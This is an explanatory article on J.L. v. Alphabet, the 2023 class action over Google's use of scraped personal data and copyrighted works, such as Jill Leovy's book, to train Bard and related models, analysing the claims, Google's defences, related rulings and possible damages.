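# J.L. v. Alphabet: the 2023 class action over the data Google used to train Bard and other AI models

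## Who sued Google in July 2023, and what did they say it had done?

*J.L. v. Alphabet Inc.* is a lawsuit over the data Google used to build its generative AI products, which produce text, pictures or music on request. Clarkson Law Firm, which describes itself as a public interest firm, filed it on 11 July 2023 in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, as case number 3:23-cv-03440. The plaintiffs accused Google of taking personal information and copyrighted works from across the internet, and private data from its own services such as Gmail, without consent or payment. The suit continues as *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, and only copyright claims remain.

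### The parties and the people they wanted to represent

Eight people brought the case under their initials, with J.L. named first. They said they withheld their names for security and privacy reasons, according to *Generative AI* (Campus, 2023), a post on a copyright law blog. J.L. was a best-selling author and investigative journalist from Texas. Another plaintiff was a professor and actor from California. The others were ordinary internet users, some of them minors. *Google's A.I. Service Draws Early Copyright And Privacy Class Action* (MoginRubin, 2023) lists the services that different plaintiffs used, which were Gmail, Google's search engine, YouTube, Google Play, Bard itself, online dating sites, Facebook, Snapchat, Instagram and X. One plaintiff was a 13-year-old girl. Her lawyers wrote that she had not known that what she shared on such platforms would be used to produce the answers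 Bard gives to strangers.

The lawyers needed an author for the copyright claims and everyday users for the privacy claims, because a plaintiff can normally sue only over a wrong she has suffered herself.

The plaintiffs initially sued Google LLC, its parent company Alphabet, and Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory. According to Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet*, they voluntarily dropped Alphabet and Google DeepMind in September 2023, and Google LLC has been the only defendant since.

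The lawsuit was filed as a proposed class action. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of a large group with the same complaint, so that one judgment or settlement can cover them all. The class is only "proposed" until a judge certifies it, which requires deciding that the claims are similar enough and that the named plaintiffs can properly represent the rest of the group.

Clarkson proposed two classes, whose definitions The Fashion Law's *Google Sued for “Stealing” Vast Amounts of Consumer Data for AI Products* (2023) quotes. The first covered everyone in the United States whose personal information the defendants had accessed, collected, tracked, taken or used without consent or authorization. The second covered everyone in the country who owned a US copyright in any work the defendants had used as training data. J.L. could belong to both. By the plaintiffs' account, the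 personal-information class would include nearly every American who has ever gone online, but membership depends on whether a person consented, which was one of the points in dispute. The copyright class has a more practical difficulty, because identifying its members requires knowing what Google trained on.

### The products and the text behind them

The plaintiffs named five products. Bard was a chatbot that competed with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Google had released a test version in the United States in March 2023. Imagen made pictures from written descriptions, and MusicLM made music from them. Duet AI drafted text in Gmail and Google Docs, generated images for slides and summarised meetings. Gemini was still in development, and Google was promoting it as a model that would handle many types of data at once. Google later renamed Bard Gemini. The plaintiffs' allegations about training data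 mostly concerned LaMDA, the language model behind Bard.

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers first gather text in bulk, often by web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. They split this training data into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model reads a passage and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text.

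Google had published figures on the scale of LaMDA's training. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report a dataset of 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens, drawn from 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues. The largest version of the model had 137 billion parameters, and Google trained it for about 58 days on 1,024 of its own chips. Developers have to copy text before a model can learn from it, which is why copyright law is relevant. In the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed in the same case that December, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that Google made copies when it collected the text and more during training, and that a final copy stays permanently in the model's parameters.

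The plaintiffs correctly stated the size of the LaMDA dataset, which is called Infiniset. They then turned to one of its components, C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a collection of English web text that Google had prepared for training language models. An appendix to the LaMDA paper gives each component's share of the dataset, and the word counts below are those shares multiplied by 1.56 trillion.

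| Part of Infiniset | Share | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue from public forums | 50% | 780 billion |
| C4 | 12.5% | 195 billion |
| Code documents | 12.5% | 195 billion |
| Wikipedia | 12.5% | 195 billion |
| Other web pages | 12.5% | 195 billion |

The C4 figure is larger than C4 itself. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus and counted 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents. The discrepancy is even greater for Wikipedia, since the whole English edition runs to only a few billion words. Most likely, the percentages describe the mixture the model trained on, and Google's engineers used some of the text more than once. So C4 supplied about 195 billion words' worth of training, but probably fewer than 156 billion distinct words.

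C4 makes up an eighth of Infiniset, the dataset used to train LaMDA, and got most of the attention because outsiders can search it. Half of Infiniset was conversation from public forums, which is arguably more important for the privacy claims because the plaintiffs wrote that personal data, "especially conversational data between humans", was the most valuable kind for Google's products. But the LaMDA paper gives little detail about which forums Google used, so people who suspect their old posts were included have no easy way to check.

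C4 in turn comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit project that scrapes the web and gives the results away. The plaintiffs described Common Crawl as petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of pages collected over twelve years. C4 is much smaller. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper in which Google researchers introduced the corpus, puts it at about 750 gigabytes. The researchers started with a single monthly snapshot, from April 2019. They removed lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing any word on a list of obscenities, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. Dodge and colleagues counted 1.4 trillion tokens of English in the snapshot before the other filters, so about one token in nine survived.

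The plaintiffs also objected that Common Crawl existed for research and education and was never meant to become a commercial product. This may be a fair criticism of Google's conduct, but its legal force is less clear. Common Crawl does not own the pages it copies, so its approval could not determine whether Google had wronged the people who wrote them.

### Open web, closed sites and Gmail

At its broadest, the complaint accused Google of taking "everything ever created and shared on the internet". The lawyers used that phrase to group together three kinds of data, though they had very different amounts of evidence for each.

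The plaintiffs had good evidence that Google had trained on data from the open web, most of it from Google itself. The LaMDA paper lists public forums, Wikipedia and web pages as sources, and Google's privacy policy mentioned training on public data. Google could deny little of this, and the argument was over whether it had needed permission. Timothy Giordano, a partner at Clarkson Law Firm, stated the plaintiffs' position in the firm's *Google Data Harvesting Lawsuit Filed*: "'Publicly available' has never meant free to use for any purpose." The evidence was weaker for the plaintiffs' specific examples, which Search Engine Land reported included photographs from dating sites, Spotify playlists and TikTok videos. Text scraped from the web for LaMDA would not normally contain photographs or videos, so those examples would need evidence about some other model.

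The plaintiffs also alleged that Google had "illegally accessed restricted, subscription-based websites" and had taken books from pirate sites. For these claims they could draw on an analysis of the C4 corpus that the *Washington Post* had published in April 2023. Friedman, summarising the analysis in *AI Models Have More Than Likely Been Trained on Your Website*, reports that Scribd, a subscription library of books and documents, was the third-largest site in the corpus. C4 also held text from b-ok.org, which offered pirated e-books until the US Justice Department seized it. Dodge and colleagues had found Scribd among the 25 largest sites two years earlier.

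This is decent evidence that pirated books reached Google's training data, and J.L. said that a stolen PDF of her own book was among them. It is much weaker evidence that Google broke into restricted sites, because Common Crawl's software did the copying for C4 and Google used the result. Scribd's presence in C4 doesn't show that anyone got past a paywall either, since a subscription site can leave some of its text open to every visitor.

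The most alarming allegation, about Google's own services, was also the least supported. The plaintiffs wrote that Google had fed data from Gmail and Google Search into its products. The legal news report *Google Accused Of Stealing Data From Gmail Accounts To Train AI Chatbot* (Mealey's, 2023) led with the claim that this included private data in the plaintiffs' own email accounts. The Fashion Law and MoginRubin both discuss the complaint at some length and repeat the Gmail allegation, but neither mentions any document, leak or test of Bard that would support it. The plaintiffs seem to have argued that Google had the motive and the opportunity, because private conversation is useful for training a chatbot and Google has a great deal of it.

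Thoppilan and colleagues, however, describe LaMDA's training set as public dialogue and other public web documents, which would exclude email. This is Google's own account, and it does not establish whether Duet AI or Gemini was trained on email. Plaintiffs can sometimes fill such gaps with the defendant's internal records, but only if the case reaches discovery.

### The figure of 200 million works

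The plaintiffs made the widely reported claim that Google had infringed "at least 200 million materials explicitly protected by copyright". MediaPost's *Google Engaged In 'Mass Theft' To Train AI, Lawsuit Alleges* notes that many of the allegations drew on press reports, and points to the *Washington Post* analysis in which reporters found the copyright symbol more than 200 million times in a dataset called C4. Google does not offer its own copy of C4 for download, so the reporters used one re-created by the Allen Institute for AI, as they explained in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*.

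The number of works with a copyright notice in C4 is probably a good deal lower than the 200 million copyright symbols found there, though nobody has published a count. One web page can carry the symbol several times, under a photograph, beside a quotation and at the foot of the page, and a company can put the same notice on ten thousand pages. If every symbol had been on a separate page, 55% of C4's 365 million documents would have had one, which seems high for a corpus whose makers had removed every line without closing punctuation.

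The complaint's figure may also be too low. American law has not required a copyright notice since 1989, so a blog post or forum comment of any originality is protected whether or not its writer typed the symbol. Most of C4's 365 million documents therefore contain something protected, and C4 was only an eighth of Infiniset, the training mixture. The number of protected works in Infiniset may easily exceed 200 million, and the complaint's figure does not measure it. The word "infringed" also assumes the copying was unlawful, which it is not if a defence such as fair use applies.

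### The privacy policy of 1 July 2023

On 28 June 2023, about two weeks before it sued Google, Clarkson Law Firm filed a 157-page *Class Action Complaint* against OpenAI. The plaintiffs in that case were also identified by their initials, and five of those sets of initials reappear in the Google complaint. K&L Gates' *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the United States* (2023) treats the two suits as a pair, and in both Clarkson warned of dangers from AI that went well beyond the use of people's data. Unlike the OpenAI complaint, the Google complaint made copyright claims as well as privacy claims.

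Google changed its privacy policy on 1 July, between the two filings. It had previously told users it might collect publicly available information to train its "language models". The new text changed this to "AI models" and named Bard and Cloud AI among the products, as VPNOverview's *Google Says It Will Use Publicly Available Data to Train AI* shows. A separate part of the policy covered data from Google's own users. 9to5Google reported that Google had for some time allowed itself to use such data for research and development, including work on Google Translate.

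The plaintiffs called the change Google's first public acknowledgement of years of secret scraping, and pointed out that it came three days after the suit against OpenAI. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon had already given a milder account, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Google scrapes public data to train AI* (2023). She said the company had "long been transparent" and that the update "simply clarifies that newer services like Bard are also included".

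Google is right on the narrow point that the change was not its "first public acknowledgement". The older wording already covered language models, including the one Bard runs on, and the LaMDA paper had been public since January 2022. But the change was more than a clarification for Imagen and MusicLM, which make pictures and music and which few readers would have recognised as "language models". It is also unclear whom a privacy policy binds. Someone who posted on an unrelated forum in 2015 had no reason to read either version of Google's policy, and even if she had read it, that would not mean she had agreed to the practice it disclosed.

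Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, answered the lawsuit in the same terms as Muldoon. She told MediaPost through a spokesperson that the company had "been clear for years" that it trained on data from public sources. She said American law supported using public information "to create new beneficial uses" and called the claims baseless. Her statement, as MediaPost printed it, did not mention Gmail.

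## Which laws did the plaintiffs say Google had broken, and how did Google answer?

The plaintiffs made ten claims in the July 2023 complaint. Two concerned privacy, five concerned property and business conduct, and three concerned copyright. The copyright claims were under federal law and the rest were under state law, mainly California's.

Google answered in mid-October 2023 with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end claims at the start on the grounds that the complaint does not support them, even if every fact in it is true. The judge does not weigh evidence at that stage, so the plaintiffs did not yet have to prove what was in Google's training data, but they did have to describe what Google had done to them in enough detail to make their claims plausible. Google's lawyers concentrated on this requirement. MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of 'Mass Theft' Claims Over AI Training*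 quotes them calling the complaint an "anti-AI polemic". They said the plaintiffs had not explained what personal information Google had collected, whether any of it appeared in the output of Google's AI services, or how anyone had been harmed. They also argued more broadly that "using publicly available information to learn is not stealing".

### Privacy in what people post publicly

The two privacy claims overlap. Invasion of privacy under the California constitution requires a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that privacy. Intrusion upon seclusion is a judge-made claim against people who pry into others' private affairs. Courts usually consider the two together, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Google's Motion to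 Dismiss* (2026). They ask whether the plaintiff reasonably expected privacy and whether the intrusion was highly offensive. To decide whether it was highly offensive, they consider the likely harm, the setting, the intruder's motives and whether social norms excuse the conduct.

The plaintiffs had to explain how information could be private after its owner had put it on the internet. Their lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm said in announcing the suit that people had shared it "for specific purposes, not one of which was to train large language models". Someone who describes her illness on a patients' forum knows that strangers may read the post, but she may not expect a company to copy it, along with everything else she has written, to build a commercial product. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the *California Law Review*, defends a similar view. It argues that scraping violates nearly all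 the main principles of privacy law, including consent and limits on secondary use, and that public availability should not give scrapers "a free pass".

This is a reasonable account of what many people expect, but the article's principles come largely from data-protection statutes. The plaintiffs' two claims required an intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and it is harder to describe software reading a public page that way.

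Google said the plaintiffs had admitted that their information was public and had never identified any that was "private and sensitive". It added that they did not allege that Google had accessed private servers, or that Bard had ever shared personal information about any of them. Google also challenged the plaintiffs' standing, as The Fashion Law's *Google Angling for Dismissal in AI Lawsuit Accusing it of “Stealing” Data* (2023) explains. Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and Google said the plaintiffs had described no present harm to any particular person.

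Public availability is a good defense for using forum posts, but it doesn't cover Gmail, because emails are not public. It helped Google that the plaintiffs had not identified any email it had used. Google kept to the same position after the plaintiffs amended their complaint. In February 2024, it argued that people have no privacy interest in what they themselves have disclosed publicly, according to Law360's *Google Says UCL, Other Claims In AI Training Lawsuit Fail* (2024).

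By late 2026 no court appears to have decided whether people keep a privacy interest in public posts that a company scrapes to train AI. The closest rulings concern private data, and they depend on how much detail the plaintiffs could give. In July 2026 a judge in the same federal district dismissed *Thele v. Google*, in which users complained that Google had switched on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Wen, a lawyer writing on the blog *Inside Class Actions*, reports that the users listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" gleaned but identified no data that it had accessed or used. The judge found no concrete harm but allowed the users to file a corrected complaint, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

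Users of Google's Chrome browser have had more success in *Calhoun v. Google*, which they filed in 2020. Google had told them that Chrome would not send their stored personal information to Google unless they turned on a feature called Sync. They left Sync off and allege that Chrome sent Google their browsing history and other data anyway. In June 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California again rejected Google's argument that these users had no reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because of what Google had told them about Sync.

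The Chrome users could identify both the data Google had taken and the promise it had broken. In *J.L. v. Alphabet*, someone who had posted on a public forum might have been able to identify her posts, but Google had made her no promise about them. The Gmail users had a stronger claim to privacy but no evidence that Google had trained on their messages.

### Personal data as property

The plaintiffs also accused Google of stealing personal data. The table lists the five claims about property and business conduct. The allegations come from The Fashion Law's list of the claims in the July 2023 complaint, and Google's answers come from The Fashion Law's later article on the motion.

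| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What the plaintiffs alleged | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larceny or receipt of stolen property | The defendant stole property, or kept it knowing that someone else had stolen it | Google stole personal data from the internet | No property interest, theft or injury |
| Conversion | The defendant took or used the plaintiff's property as its own | Google used people's data as if it owned it | No property interest, taking or injury |
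| Unjust enrichment | The defendant gained a benefit that it would be unjust to keep without paying | Google profited from data it had not paid for | Not an independent claim, and no facts that would oblige Google to pay |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused harm | Google had to take care in obtaining training data, keep private information out of it, and destroy data it had no right to hold | No such duty and no injury |
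| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost the plaintiff money or property | Google collected and used personal data illegally | No qualifying loss, and no unlawful, unfair or fraudulent conduct |

Several of these claims depended on whether people own their personal data. The plaintiffs said people do, and that ownership includes the right to sell the data and to exclude others from it. They cited *Calhoun*, as Campus notes. In March 2021, Judge Lucy Koh ruled in that case that people have a "property interest in their personal information". Giblin (2022), in *How Treating Data as Property Could Open the Door*, called the ruling a significant expansion of a growing trend in the courts. Koh also held that losing personal information counts as an economic injury under the Unfair Competition Law, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. This helped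 the plaintiffs because only someone who has lost money or property can sue under that statute.

But the Chrome users in *Calhoun* had stronger facts than the plaintiffs in *J.L.* In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), Koh found that a reasonable user could have understood Google to be saying that it would not receive the data at all. The Chrome users had tried to keep their browsing history private. It is much harder to claim a right to exclude others from a comment one has posted publicly. Conversion also normally involves depriving owners of something, and people whose posts Google copied still had them.

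The plaintiffs could reply that the data had a price. They wrote that there was "a mature commercial market for such data", and that taking it for free gave Google an unfair advantage over smaller companies that paid. This is good evidence that data is valuable in bulk, but it does not show that any plaintiff had lost a sale, since buyers want very large collections and one person's posts would probably sell for almost nothing.

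The court in *Calhoun* later refused to certify a class because it would have to decide person by person whether users had consented, and the remaining plaintiffs are pursuing their claims individually. Membership of the personal-information class in *J.L.* also depended on consent, so Google could have raised the same objection.

The plaintiffs compared Google to Clearview AI to argue that public data can still be off limits. Clearview had scraped billions of publicly available photographs from websites and social media to build a facial recognition product, and regulators in the United States and Britain took action against it. The plaintiffs said Google had behaved the same way. They argued in particular that Google should have registered in California as a data broker, which would have given people a chance to delete their data or opt out before Google trained on it.

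Clearview did get into legal trouble for scraping public material, but much of the action against it relied on laws that were not available to the plaintiffs, such as British data-protection law and an Illinois statute on biometric data, which covers measurements of the face. The data-broker argument was also open to question. California defines a data broker as a business that sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship, and it is not obvious that training a chatbot on someone's posts amounts to selling that person's information.

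The Unfair Competition Law claim had a similar problem. That statute lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other laws, and these plaintiffs relied partly on the California Consumer Privacy Act. They said Google had not given people the notice that state law requires at or before collection, and that it could not completely remove a person's data from Bard afterwards. However, the Act does not cover information that consumers have lawfully made available to the general public, and it does not allow a breach of its terms to be the basis for a private suit under another law. Google's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had shown no underlying statutory violation. They also said the plaintiffs did not adequately allege having read a privacy policy, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2023), and it is hard to claim that a policy deceived you if you never read it.

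### Copyright preemption and *Tremblay v. OpenAI*

Google also argued that the federal Copyright Act preempted all five claims in the table. The Act overrides a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers, such as writing or pictures, and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright already provides, such as control over copying and display. A plaintiff whose claim is preempted can sue only for copyright infringement.

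Suppose a woman writes a blog post about her divorce, and Google scrapes it to train a model. She sues for conversion because Google copied the post without her consent. The post is original writing, so it is covered by copyright, which exists mainly to prevent unauthorized copying. Her conversion claim is in substance a copyright claim, and a judge would probably dismiss it. Her case would be different if she had kept the post in a private account and Google had broken into it, because she could complain about the intrusion as well as the copying.

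Preemption can leave a blogger with no claim she can bring. She would lose the state claim because copyright law covers her post, but American authors generally cannot sue for infringement until they register the work with the Copyright Office, and few people register their blog posts.

In a passage that The Fashion Law quotes, Google's lawyers described the plaintiffs' state claims as "copyright claims masquerading as state law property claims". That description fits posts, photographs and books well, but it fits someone's search history or date of birth less well because copyright does not protect bare facts. Google did not argue that copyright law preempted the two privacy claims.

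*Tremblay v. OpenAI* gives a good idea of how the judge might have treated these claims. In that case, a group of authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their books. In February 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who was then also handling the Google case, dismissed their negligence and unjust enrichment claims with leave to amend. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc*, she found that the authors had not shown that OpenAI owed them a duty to safeguard their works, and had not alleged that it obtained a benefit from them "through fraud, mistake, coercion, or request".

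She let one part of the unfair competition claim continue, on the theory that training on the books for profit was an unfair practice, but warned in a footnote that the Copyright Act might preempt it. On 30 July 2024 she held that the Act did preempt the claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Unfair Competition Claim in Sarah Silverman Case* (2024) quotes her finding that it was "qualitatively the same" as the direct infringement claim. This time she did not let the plaintiffs amend, and only the direct infringement claim remained, according to Akin's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024).

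Other judges have mostly gone the same way:

- In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit by the social media company X against Bright Data, a scraping firm, partly because of preemption, as Courthouse News' *Judge tosses X's contract claims against data scraping company* reports.
- In March 2025 YouTube creators who were suing OpenAI did not oppose the dismissal of their unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).
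- In December 2025 a New York judge confirmed earlier rulings that the Copyright Act preempts unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025).

These rulings make it unlikely that the property claims could have succeeded for creative work. They tell us less about personal information, because those cases concerned books, videos, articles or a platform's content. The *J.L.* plaintiffs might also have had a slightly better case for unjust enrichment than the *Tremblay* plaintiffs, since they accused Google of taking data in secret. But taking data in secret is not quite the same as fraud, and Google had already mentioned in its privacy policy that it trained language models on public information.

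### Jill Leovy's book

J.L., the author among the plaintiffs, was Jill Leovy. The plaintiffs gave their names in an amended complaint in January 2024, as Law360's *Plaintiffs Amend Claims Accusing Google Of Data Theft To Train AI Chatbot* (2024) reported. The consolidated complaint filed that December, *In Re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2024), identifies her book as *Ghettoside: A True Story of Murder in America*.

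In the July 2023 complaint, she alleged that Google had trained Bard on a pirated PDF of the book. She also said that Bard would summarise the book chapter by chapter on request and that it "offers to regenerate the text of her book verbatim", as ClassAction.org's *Google Hit with Class Action Over Alleged Use of Private, Copyrighted Data* quotes. She argued that people would have less reason to buy the book, and she claimed lost profits.

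Her main claim was direct infringement, which requires a plaintiff to own a copyright and show that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. Google's engineers could have copied *Ghettoside* into a training dataset, where no reader would see it, or Bard could have reproduced passages in its answers. Either might infringe her copyright on its own, and each requires different evidence.

To show that Google had copied *Ghettoside* during training, the lawyers in the consolidated case pointed to copies on three pirate sites, including Z-Library, and an excerpt on Scribd. They wrote that these sites were sources for C4 and Infiniset, and that the book's presence on them "means Google copied and reproduced it multiple times". That doesn't follow, because the snapshot of the web behind C4 did not include every page of every site, and the text of a page offering a PDF doesn't include the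 text of the PDF itself. The book may well have been in Google's training data, but the links show only where someone could download it.

The evidence of copying in Bard's answers was weaker still. A chatbot could produce a chapter summary from reviews and study guides, and a summary in new words does not usually infringe copyright. Bard's offer to reproduce a book was not itself a copy, and chatbots often offer to do things they cannot do. The obvious test was to accept the offer and compare the result with the book, but the accounts of the July 2023 complaint do not mention anyone doing so.

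Google's lawyers took advantage of this by arguing that Leovy had to show "substantial similarity" between her book and Bard or its output, meaning that the two shared a significant amount of protected expression, and that she had not tried to. They also argued that "merely providing information about a copyrighted book" is not infringement, according to CoinGeek's *Google asks court to dismiss AI data scraping class action*. Both points are sound for Bard's answers, but neither addresses copying during training, because a copy of the whole book in a dataset would be identical to the original. In *Tremblay*, OpenAI did not ask the judge to dismiss the direct infringement claim.

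The vicarious infringement claim depended more heavily on output. A company is vicariously liable when it profits directly from someone else's infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. The claim therefore requires an underlying infringement, and Google said the plaintiffs had not shown how its services' output infringed any particular work. Martínez-Olguín dismissed the same claim in *Tremblay* because the authors had not identified any ChatGPT answer that was substantially similar to their books. She rejected their argument that every answer infringed because the model had learned from their writing.

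The last copyright claim was under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which in some circumstances forbids removing copyright management information, such as a work's title, author and copyright notice. Google replied that the plaintiffs had not explained how it had removed this information from any particular work. They might have found an example in C4, because its filter for closing punctuation would have removed a line such as "Copyright 2015 Jill Leovy". But they would have had difficulty showing intent. The Act applies to someone who removes the information intentionally and has reason to know that this will assist or conceal infringement, and using a filter to tidy up web pages does not obviously meet that test. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* lost on this claim too, partly because the ChatGPT answers they had attached to their complaints repeatedly mentioned their names.

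Google's main defence for copying during training was fair use, which permits some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Google mentioned fair use in its motion but said the plaintiffs' vagueness made its defences difficult to assess. The plaintiffs had already argued against fair use, saying that Google had copied whole works and given their owners no way to opt out. They cited an appeals court's statement that copying an entire work "militates against a finding of fair use".

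Copying whole works weighs against fair use, but Google had overcome that objection before. In 2015 an appeals court held that Google's scanning of entire books for a search engine was fair use, because the search engine served a very different purpose from the books and showed readers only snippets. Leovy's better argument was that Bard could harm the market for books. A search engine helps readers find a book, but she said Bard could give them a detailed summary, or even the text, in its place. Judges began to rule on market harm in other AI cases in 2025.

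## What did the plaintiffs ask the court to order?

The plaintiffs asked for money and injunctions, which are court orders telling a defendant to do something or to stop doing it. Some concerned how Google collected data, and others would have put its AI products under outside supervision, regardless of what data Google had trained them on. The two main demands Clarkson Law Firm announced were a temporary freeze on commercial use of the technology and "data dividends" for everyone whose information Google had used.

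### Orders about data and orders about AI products

The table groups the orders that Campus and The Fashion Law list, together with the freeze.

| Order sought | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Stop taking data illegally from the internet | The alleged taking of data |
| Let anyone who uses the internet opt out of data collection | The alleged taking of data |
| Disclose clearly what data Google collects | The alleged taking of data |
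| Delete the data already taken, or pay its owners | The alleged taking of data |
| Freeze commercial use until safeguards exist | Both |
| Get an independent "AI Council" to approve each use of a product before release | AI products in general |
| Take responsibility for what the products do and produce | AI products in general |
| Add technical safety measures | AI products in general |
| Adopt cybersecurity safeguards chosen by the council, and monitor networks for threats | AI products in general |

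The orders about data follow fairly naturally from the plaintiffs' claims, since a judge could sensibly tell Google to stop collecting posts it had no right to. An opt-out would only affect future collection, though. Deleting a post from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and the only sure way to do that is to train a new model without the post. So if Google had chosen to delete the data rather than pay for it, it would often have had to retrain its models.

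The AI Council would have been a much bigger step. The plaintiffs wanted its members, whom they described as "thought leaders", to approve uses of Google's products in advance. For example, Google would have needed the council's permission before offering Bard to hospitals for summarising patients' notes. Drug companies need similar permission from the Food and Drug Administration, but Congress created that agency and told it to judge whether drugs are safe and effective. Campus's list of the council's duties includes no such standard.

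The safety measures also had little to do with scraping. Coinspeaker's *Google Facing Lawsuit Over Misusing Personal Data to Train Its AI Models* (2023) reports that the plaintiffs wanted measures to keep the technology from surpassing human intelligence. Some people consider that a serious danger, but paying for all the training data would not have reduced it. The cybersecurity terms resemble what lawyers request after hackers steal a company's customer records, but these plaintiffs accused Google itself of taking the data.

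The scope of the freeze is unclear. Clarkson's announcement mentions only "further commercial use", while Market Realist's *Google Sued for Stealing User Data to Train AI* (2023) says the freeze would also have covered development. A freeze on commercial use alone would have let Google keep training Gemini, which it had not yet released, but a freeze on development would not. Clarkson said the freeze should last until "reasonable guardrails" were in place, a condition with no date and no test for whether Google had met it.

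Clarkson also called the freeze "immediate" relief, but plaintiffs who want an order before trial have to file a motion in addition to the complaint and normally show that they are likely to win. Press coverage of the case does not mention such a motion.

### Data dividends and the $5 billion figure

Campus reports that the plaintiffs asked for a jury trial and for actual, statutory and punitive damages. Actual damages compensate for a loss the plaintiff can prove. Statutory damages are set in advance by law, so a plaintiff can recover them without proving a loss. Punitive damages, also called exemplary damages, punish especially bad conduct.

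The data dividends were to come from an "AI Monetary Fund" run by an outside administrator. The plaintiffs wanted the dividends to be "ongoing" for as long as Google's products depended on people's data, whereas ordinary damages are a single payment for a past wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom had proposed a data dividend for California in 2019, but the state never created one.

Accounts of the complaint do not include a formula for dividing the money. Paying everyone the same amount would have been simple, but someone with twenty years of forum posts would have received no more than someone who wrote a single restaurant review. Paying people according to what their data contributed would have been fairer, but the administrator would have needed to know whose data Google had used and how much each piece had improved the model. Nobody can reliably measure that improvement for hundreds of millions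 of people.

Reports also conflict on the total damages. Akin's *Class Action Suit Challenges Google Data Scraping and AI Use* (2023) gives "nearly $5 billion", and Search Engine Land's *Google sued for allegedly stealing content, data to train AI products* gives "at least $5 billion". Gizmodo reported $5 million, and none of the three explains its figure.

The most likely explanation is a rule about which cases federal courts can hear. They can take most large class actions under state law only if more than $5 million is at stake, so lawyers routinely write that their case exceeds that amount. Gizmodo's number matches this minimum exactly. The billions may come from a similar statement with a larger number. If so, that figure is the lawyers' rough estimate of the amount in dispute rather than a total reached by adding up losses.

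Even $5 billion, shared equally among 250 million Americans, would give each person only $20, before lawyers' fees and the cost of running the fund. Google would have to pay another $5 billion every year to make that an annual dividend.

### Damages for copyright infringement

Authors could receive much more, because the Copyright Act sets minimum payments. A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages instead of actual damages and the infringer's profits. The court then awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility.

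The award is per work, so it makes no difference how many times Google copied a book during training. The owner must usually have registered the work before the infringement began, with a short grace period for newly published works.

Suppose Google infringed 100,000 registered works:

| Rate | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $75 million |
| Maximum without wilful infringement | $30,000 | $3 billion |
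| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $15 billion |

The highest total is 200 times the lowest for the same copying. The result would depend heavily on what Google's staff knew and how severely a jury judged them. Google could say it honestly believed training was fair use, which would count against a finding of wilfulness. The plaintiffs could point to the pirated books in C4.

At $750 each, the 200 million works in the July 2023 complaint would come to $150 billion, thirty times the reported $5 billion. The lawyers evidently calculated their figure another way. They could not have collected $150 billion anyway, since few of those works are likely to be registered.

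Statutory damages for removing copyright management information have a separate range, from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If Google had unlawfully stripped the author's name from 100,000 works, once each, it would owe between $250 million and $2.5 billion. The minimum is more than three times the minimum for infringement, which helps explain why lawyers include this claim even though it is hard to prove.

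In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had earlier handled the Google case, gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books between Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and a class of authors and publishers. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that owners had claimed about 91% of them. That rate is nearer the bottom of the range for statutory damages than the top. The lawyers for the class received roughly $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

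Anthropic's payment of $3,000 per work is four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. At that rate, Google would pay about $300 million for 100,000 works. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected arguments that the Anthropic settlement was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

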